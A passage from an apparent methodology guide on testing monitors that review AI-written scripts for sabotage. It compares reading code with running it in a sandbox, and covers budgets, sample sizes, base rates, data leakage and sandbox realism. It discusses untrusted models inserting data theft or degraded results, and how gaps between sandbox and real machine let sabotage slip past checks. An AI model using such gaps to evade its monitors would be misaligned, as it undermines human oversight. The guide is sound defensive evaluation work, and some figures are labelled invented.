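Arms with equal budgets can still have reviewers of different quality. The read-only arm has no costs for running code, so the team could spend the savings on a better model. That is reasonable when an organisation is deciding what to buy, but the result doesn't show whether traces contain useful evidence. The team can answer both questions by running the test once with the same model and token allowance in every arm, and once with only the total budget held equal.

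To measure what the trace contributes, the reviewer should score each script after reading the text and again after seeing the trace, with the first score locked. Suppose the reviewer catches 60 of 100 sabotaged scripts from the text alone and 70 after seeing the traces. The reviewer may have caught ten more and lost none, or caught 25 more and wrongly cleared 15 that were already flagged. In the second case, the remedy would be to keep a script flagged when the reviewer has a specific suspicion about it, even if its trace looks clean.

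A changed score still doesn't prove that the trace caused the change. Two extra comparisons help:

- The reviewer reads the script again instead of seeing a trace, with the same number of tokens. This measures the effect of a second look.
- The reviewer sees the trace of the honest twin instead. If it still flags the sabotaged script as often, the harmful effects in the real trace weren't what persuaded it.

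The reviewer's explanation is weaker evidence, since models can give a correct verdict for a wrong reason. When the reviewer chooses whether to run code, the team should record the reviewer's score just before and after each run. Asking for these scores could make the reviewer more careful, so the team should not ask for them on a random subset of submissions and see whether the final verdicts differ.

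### The winner can depend on the budget

A test at one budget can give the wrong answer for every other budget. The recall figures in this table are invented.

| Budget per script | Repeated reading | Repeated sandbox runs |
|---|---|---|
| 10 cents | 45% | 0% |
| 20 cents | 52% | 25% |
| 40 cents | 57% | 48% |
| 80 cents | 60% | 66% |
| $1.60 | 61% | 78% |

Reading works well on a small budget, but repeated readings soon add little because the same model tends to miss the same things each time. Running the code catches nothing until the budget covers setting up the sandbox, but then each run with a new date or input can reach another branch. A test would show reading 27 points ahead at 20 cents and running 17 points ahead at $1.60. The two checks perform equally well somewhere between 40 and 80 cents.

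Rankings of real tools can also reverse with longer runs. *Evaluating Fuzz Testing* compared AFL with AFLFast, a modified version of AFL, on a small developer tool. After six hours, no AFL run had found a crash, while the median for AFLFast was four. After 24 hours, AFL had 14 and AFLFast had eight. Both differences were statistically significant, so a researcher who stopped at six hours would have had good evidence for a ranking that had reversed by 24 hours. *My Fuzzer Beats Them All!* (2021) also found that rankings changed between one and 24 hours, and concluded that runs shorter than eight hours could mislead on its test programs.

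*Evaluating Fuzz Testing* recommends plotting results over time from one long run, because the same plot also shows the results at shorter budgets. That works for a fuzzer that runs the same way whatever its time limit. But a language model given a one-dollar budget may use the first ten cents on background reading, and would then look worse at ten cents than a model given a ten-cent budget. For language-model reviewers, it is safer to repeat the test at several budgets, as OpenAI did when it varied its code reviewer's token allowance.

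Some rankings stay uncertain even after a lot of testing. *Robustness-Aware Evaluation and Enhancement of Mutation-Based Fuzzing for Bug Discovery* (2026) ranked 51 pairs of fuzzers by how consistently they performed. Five trials of six hours could separate 27% of the pairs, and 20 trials of 12 hours could separate 65%. Extending the 20 trials to 23 hours raised that to only 67%.

### How many submissions the test needs

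Suppose one check has a true recall of 60% and another 70%. The team wants an 80% chance of detecting this difference (the power of the test), and accepts a 5% chance of declaring a difference between two checks that are equally good (the significance level). If each check judges its own random sample of sabotaged submissions, the number each one needs is roughly

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

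where p₁ and p₂ are the two recalls, 1.96 comes from the significance level and 0.84 from the power. This gives 7.84 × 0.45 / 0.01, or about 350 per arm. Smaller differences are much more expensive to detect. Separating 60% from 65% takes about 1,470 per arm.

#### Use the same cases for both checks

If both checks judge the same submissions, McNemar's test is the standard way to compare them. It uses only the cases where the checks disagree, because the others don't help show which is better. *Operating with Data*, a statistics guide for heart surgeons, gives an example in which 36 patients had two kinds of heart scan. The scans agreed for 22 patients. Of the other 14, nine had a problem found only by the first scan and five had a problem found only by the second. The test statistic is (9 − 5)² / (9 + 5), or about 1.1, well below the 3.84 needed for significance at the 5% level.

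The number of shared cases therefore depends on how often the checks disagree. With D as the share of sabotaged cases that exactly one check catches, and d as the difference in recall, the team needs about

n = (1.96 × √D + 0.84 × √(D − d²))² / d²

| Caught only by the better check | Caught only by the worse check | Shared cases needed |
|---|---|---|
| 28% | 18% | About 360 |
| 15% | 5% | About 155 |
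| 10% | 0% | About 76 |

The top row is what we would expect if the two checks' catches were unrelated. Even then, pairing roughly halves the work of writing sabotage, because 360 shared cases replace two separate sets of 350. *Sample size calculation for data reliability and diagnostic performance* (Monti, Ambrogi and Sardanelli, 2024) gives a medical example in which comparing two methods with 95% and 90% accuracy takes 438 shared patients or 435 in each of two groups. The formula gives about the same paired figure if the two methods' errors are unrelated, and would give a lower one if both methods tended to err on the same patients.

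Reading and running may well catch different sabotage, so a team shouldn't count on the smaller sample sizes in the table. It can estimate how often the two checks disagree from a pilot or use the simulation in *evalci* (2026), a software library that lets the user set how often two models' results depend on a case's shared difficulty. *Sample size re-estimation in paired comparative diagnostic accuracy studies* proposes recalculating the sample size partway through a study. It also tabulates sick and healthy patients separately. A sabotage test should do the same with sabotaged and honest submissions, so that a gain in recall can't hide a rise in false alarms.

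Pairing helps least with the batches written against each arm, because those scores come from different submissions. The team should plan for about 350 submissions per batch, without counting on any benefit from the shared tasks.

#### Count tasks as well as submissions

Ten sabotaged versions of one backup script provide less information about a check than sabotaged versions of ten unrelated scripts. A common approximation of the effective number of submissions is the total divided by 1 + (m − 1) × ρ, where m is the number of submissions per task and ρ is the correlation between results on the same task. With 350 submissions from 35 tasks and a correlation of 0.3, the team has the equivalent of about 95 independent submissions.

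Miller's *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) examined a language-model reading test with 9,622 questions about only 588 passages. Allowing for this grouping tripled the standard error, the usual measure of uncertainty in an average. Judging the same submission repeatedly doesn't add independent cases either, although averaging the verdicts reduces random variation in the model's answers. In Miller's example with evenly spread difficulty, averaging four answers per question halves the variance, and no number of repeats can cut it by more than two thirds. If the team averages repeated verdicts to measure an arm more precisely, the average can serve as the arm's actual verdict only if the arm's budget covers the repeats.

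Comparing four arms with one another also takes six comparisons, and each one raises the chance of at least one false discovery. *evalci* offers Holm's correction, which tests the strongest result against a stricter significance threshold than the next strongest. With six comparisons, the strictest threshold is 0.05/6, and detecting a ten-point difference at that level takes about 545 independent cases per arm instead of 350.

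A statistically insignificant difference doesn't show that two checks are equally good. If the organisation would buy the cheaper one whenever the difference is below five points, it should write that margin down beforehand and test whether the data rule out a larger difference.

#### Honest submissions need their own numbers

If a check raises no false alarms on 300 honest submissions, its true false positive rate could still be about 1%. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* gives the exact upper limit as 1 − α^(1/n), where n is the number of trials and α is 0.05 for 95% confidence, which comes to 0.99% for 300 submissions. If one script in 1,000 is sabotaged and the check catches 70% of sabotaged scripts, only about 7% of flags are correct at a 1% false positive rate, while all of them are correct at a rate of zero. A test with no false alarms on 300 submissions is consistent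 with both rates. Lowering the limit to 0.1% takes about 3,000 honest submissions without a false alarm.

Small samples also make it hard to confirm that two checks have the same false positive rate. Three false alarms in 300 honest submissions suggest a rate of 1%, but are compatible with a true rate from about 0.2% to 2.9%, so two checks that appear to match could differ several-fold. Thirty false alarms in 3,000 narrow the range to about 0.7% to 1.4%. Honest scripts are much cheaper to collect than convincing sabotage, so it makes sense to collect more of them.

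### Errors that make a check look better than it is

#### Unrealistic base rates

A test set in which half the samples are sabotaged can measure recall, but its precision won't carry over to normal use, because precision depends on how common sabotage is. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), Axelsson calculated that on a network with two intrusions a day, if a detector caught every intrusion but also flagged one in 1,000 harmless events, only about 2% of its alarms would be real. A team should therefore calculate precision from the measured recall and false positive rate for several plausible rates of sabotage.

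F1 scores have the same defect because they also depend on how common the bad code is in the test set. *TESSERACT* (Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues, 2018) tested an Android malware detector trained on a set that was 90% malware. Its F1 was 0.96 when the test set was also 90% malware and 0.30 when the test set had a more realistic 10%.

The mixture can also change how a reviewer behaves. A language model that has just seen several sabotaged scripts may become more likely to flag the next one, so it should start afresh with each submission and have no information about how many are bad. Human reviewers remember earlier submissions, so sabotage has to be rare in their part of the test, which makes it slow and expensive.

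#### Leakage and biased samples

Arp and colleagues surveyed 30 security papers and found at least three methodological problems in each. In 90% of the papers, the data had at least some sampling bias, meaning that it didn't represent the real problem well. In 73%, the system had at least partly learned from information it wouldn't have in practice. Testing on cases that influenced the design is one form of this. If a team improves its reviewer's prompt after looking at sabotage the reviewer missed, it needs new cases for the final result.

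A language model's training data can include public test sets, and the team may be unable to see this leakage. Evertz and colleagues examined 72 papers on language models and security and found that leakage was present or likely in 65%. In a controlled experiment, they trained models on 20% of the test data, which raised F1 by about 0.08 to 0.11. Freshly written, unpublished tasks are the best protection. Leakage would probably help the read-only arm most, since a model can recognise text it has seen before more easily than a new trace.

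Evertz and colleagues also found that a third of the papers had, or probably had, inputs too long for the model, so part of the text was cut off. In a comparison of reading and running, this could put one method at a disadvantage without anyone noticing. For example, a long trace might lose its last few lines, where version B's downloaded helper first does something. The log should record every input that didn't fit.

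#### Mixing old and new data

When data is split at random into training and test sets, a detector can train on samples newer than the ones it is tested on. Pendlebury and colleagues collected 129,728 Android apps from three years. With a random split, two detectors had F1 scores of 0.91 and 0.83. When the detectors were trained on apps from 2014 and tested on apps from 2015 and 2016, the scores fell to 0.58 and 0.32. The random split had let them train on close relatives of the malware in the test set.

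For sabotage, the equivalent is to develop the rules and prompts on code from older AI models and test them on code from a newer one. The honest and sabotaged submissions must come from the same period, or a check could score well by telling old code from new. *TESSERACT* (2024), the extended version of the study, found that even regular retraining may not keep a detector's performance steady. An organisation should therefore repeat the comparison, at least on a small scale, when it adopts a new model.

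#### Errors in the test itself

Recent work has paid more attention to whether the measuring procedure is reliable. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that standard errors in typical language-model evaluations are 40% to 60% too small. The paper's own method includes a null test, which compares two samples from the same model, so there is no true difference to find. A team comparing checks can run the same kind of test by entering the read-only arm twice under different names. A clear difference between the two copies would mean something is wrong with the procedure.

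The opposite control is a script with sabotage so obvious that every arm should catch it, such as openly deleting the database. An arm that misses it probably has a broken prompt, a missing file or a sandbox that never started.

### A realistic sandbox and a varied set of sabotage

More than half the papers surveyed by Arp and colleagues relied at least partly on laboratory tests without discussing the practical limits of those tests. When a test compares reading code with running it, an artificial setting can favour either method. The test uses two simulated machines, one standing in for the real machine and the other serving as the checker's sandbox. If the team builds both from the same template, any machine condition that triggers the harm will hold in both, so the run-only arm will catch sabotage that it would miss in practice. The two should differ as much as the organisation's real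 sandbox differs from its real machines, for instance in data, network access, age and installed programs.

A sandbox that is too bare makes running the code look worse than it is. If half the honest scripts fail because a database is missing, their traces will be useless. The team should report how many honest scripts finished normally and what each run executed.

Starting conditions can also decide which tool performs better. *Evaluating Fuzz Testing* compared AFL and AFLFast on the same program with different starting inputs. Starting from an empty file, AFLFast found a median of 1,239 crashes and AFL found 448. Starting from a small valid file, AFLFast found 24 and AFL found 23, and the difference was no longer significant. The result of a test with one database and one set of settings might likewise depend more on that set-up than on the checks.

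The choice of sabotage has just as much influence. Take two invented checks and two kinds of sabotage:

| | Recall on open data theft | Recall on degraded results | 70% theft, 30% degraded | 30% theft, 70% degraded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading | 90% | 40% | 75% | 55% |
| Running | 50% | 80% | 59% | 71% |

Reading's recall is 16 points higher than running's with one mixture of sabotage and 16 points lower with the other, although neither check has changed. Nobody knows what mixture an untrusted model would produce. If the model used only the kind of sabotage that a check is worst at catching, reading would catch 40% and running would catch 50%. The results should therefore include each check's recall for each kind of sabotage.

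Measuring recall for each kind of sabotage takes more cases than measuring it overall. Dividing 350 submissions among the seven kinds described earlier leaves 50 of each, and a recall of 60% measured on 50 cases has a margin of error of about 14 points either way. A test of that size can show that a check misses nearly all sabotage of one kind, but not that it is slightly worse at catching that kind. The team can also reserve one kind for the final comparison, so that nobody writes a rule, a prompt or a sandbox test with it in mind. Recall on that kind is the closest available estimate of how well each check would catch sabotage that nobody had thought of.
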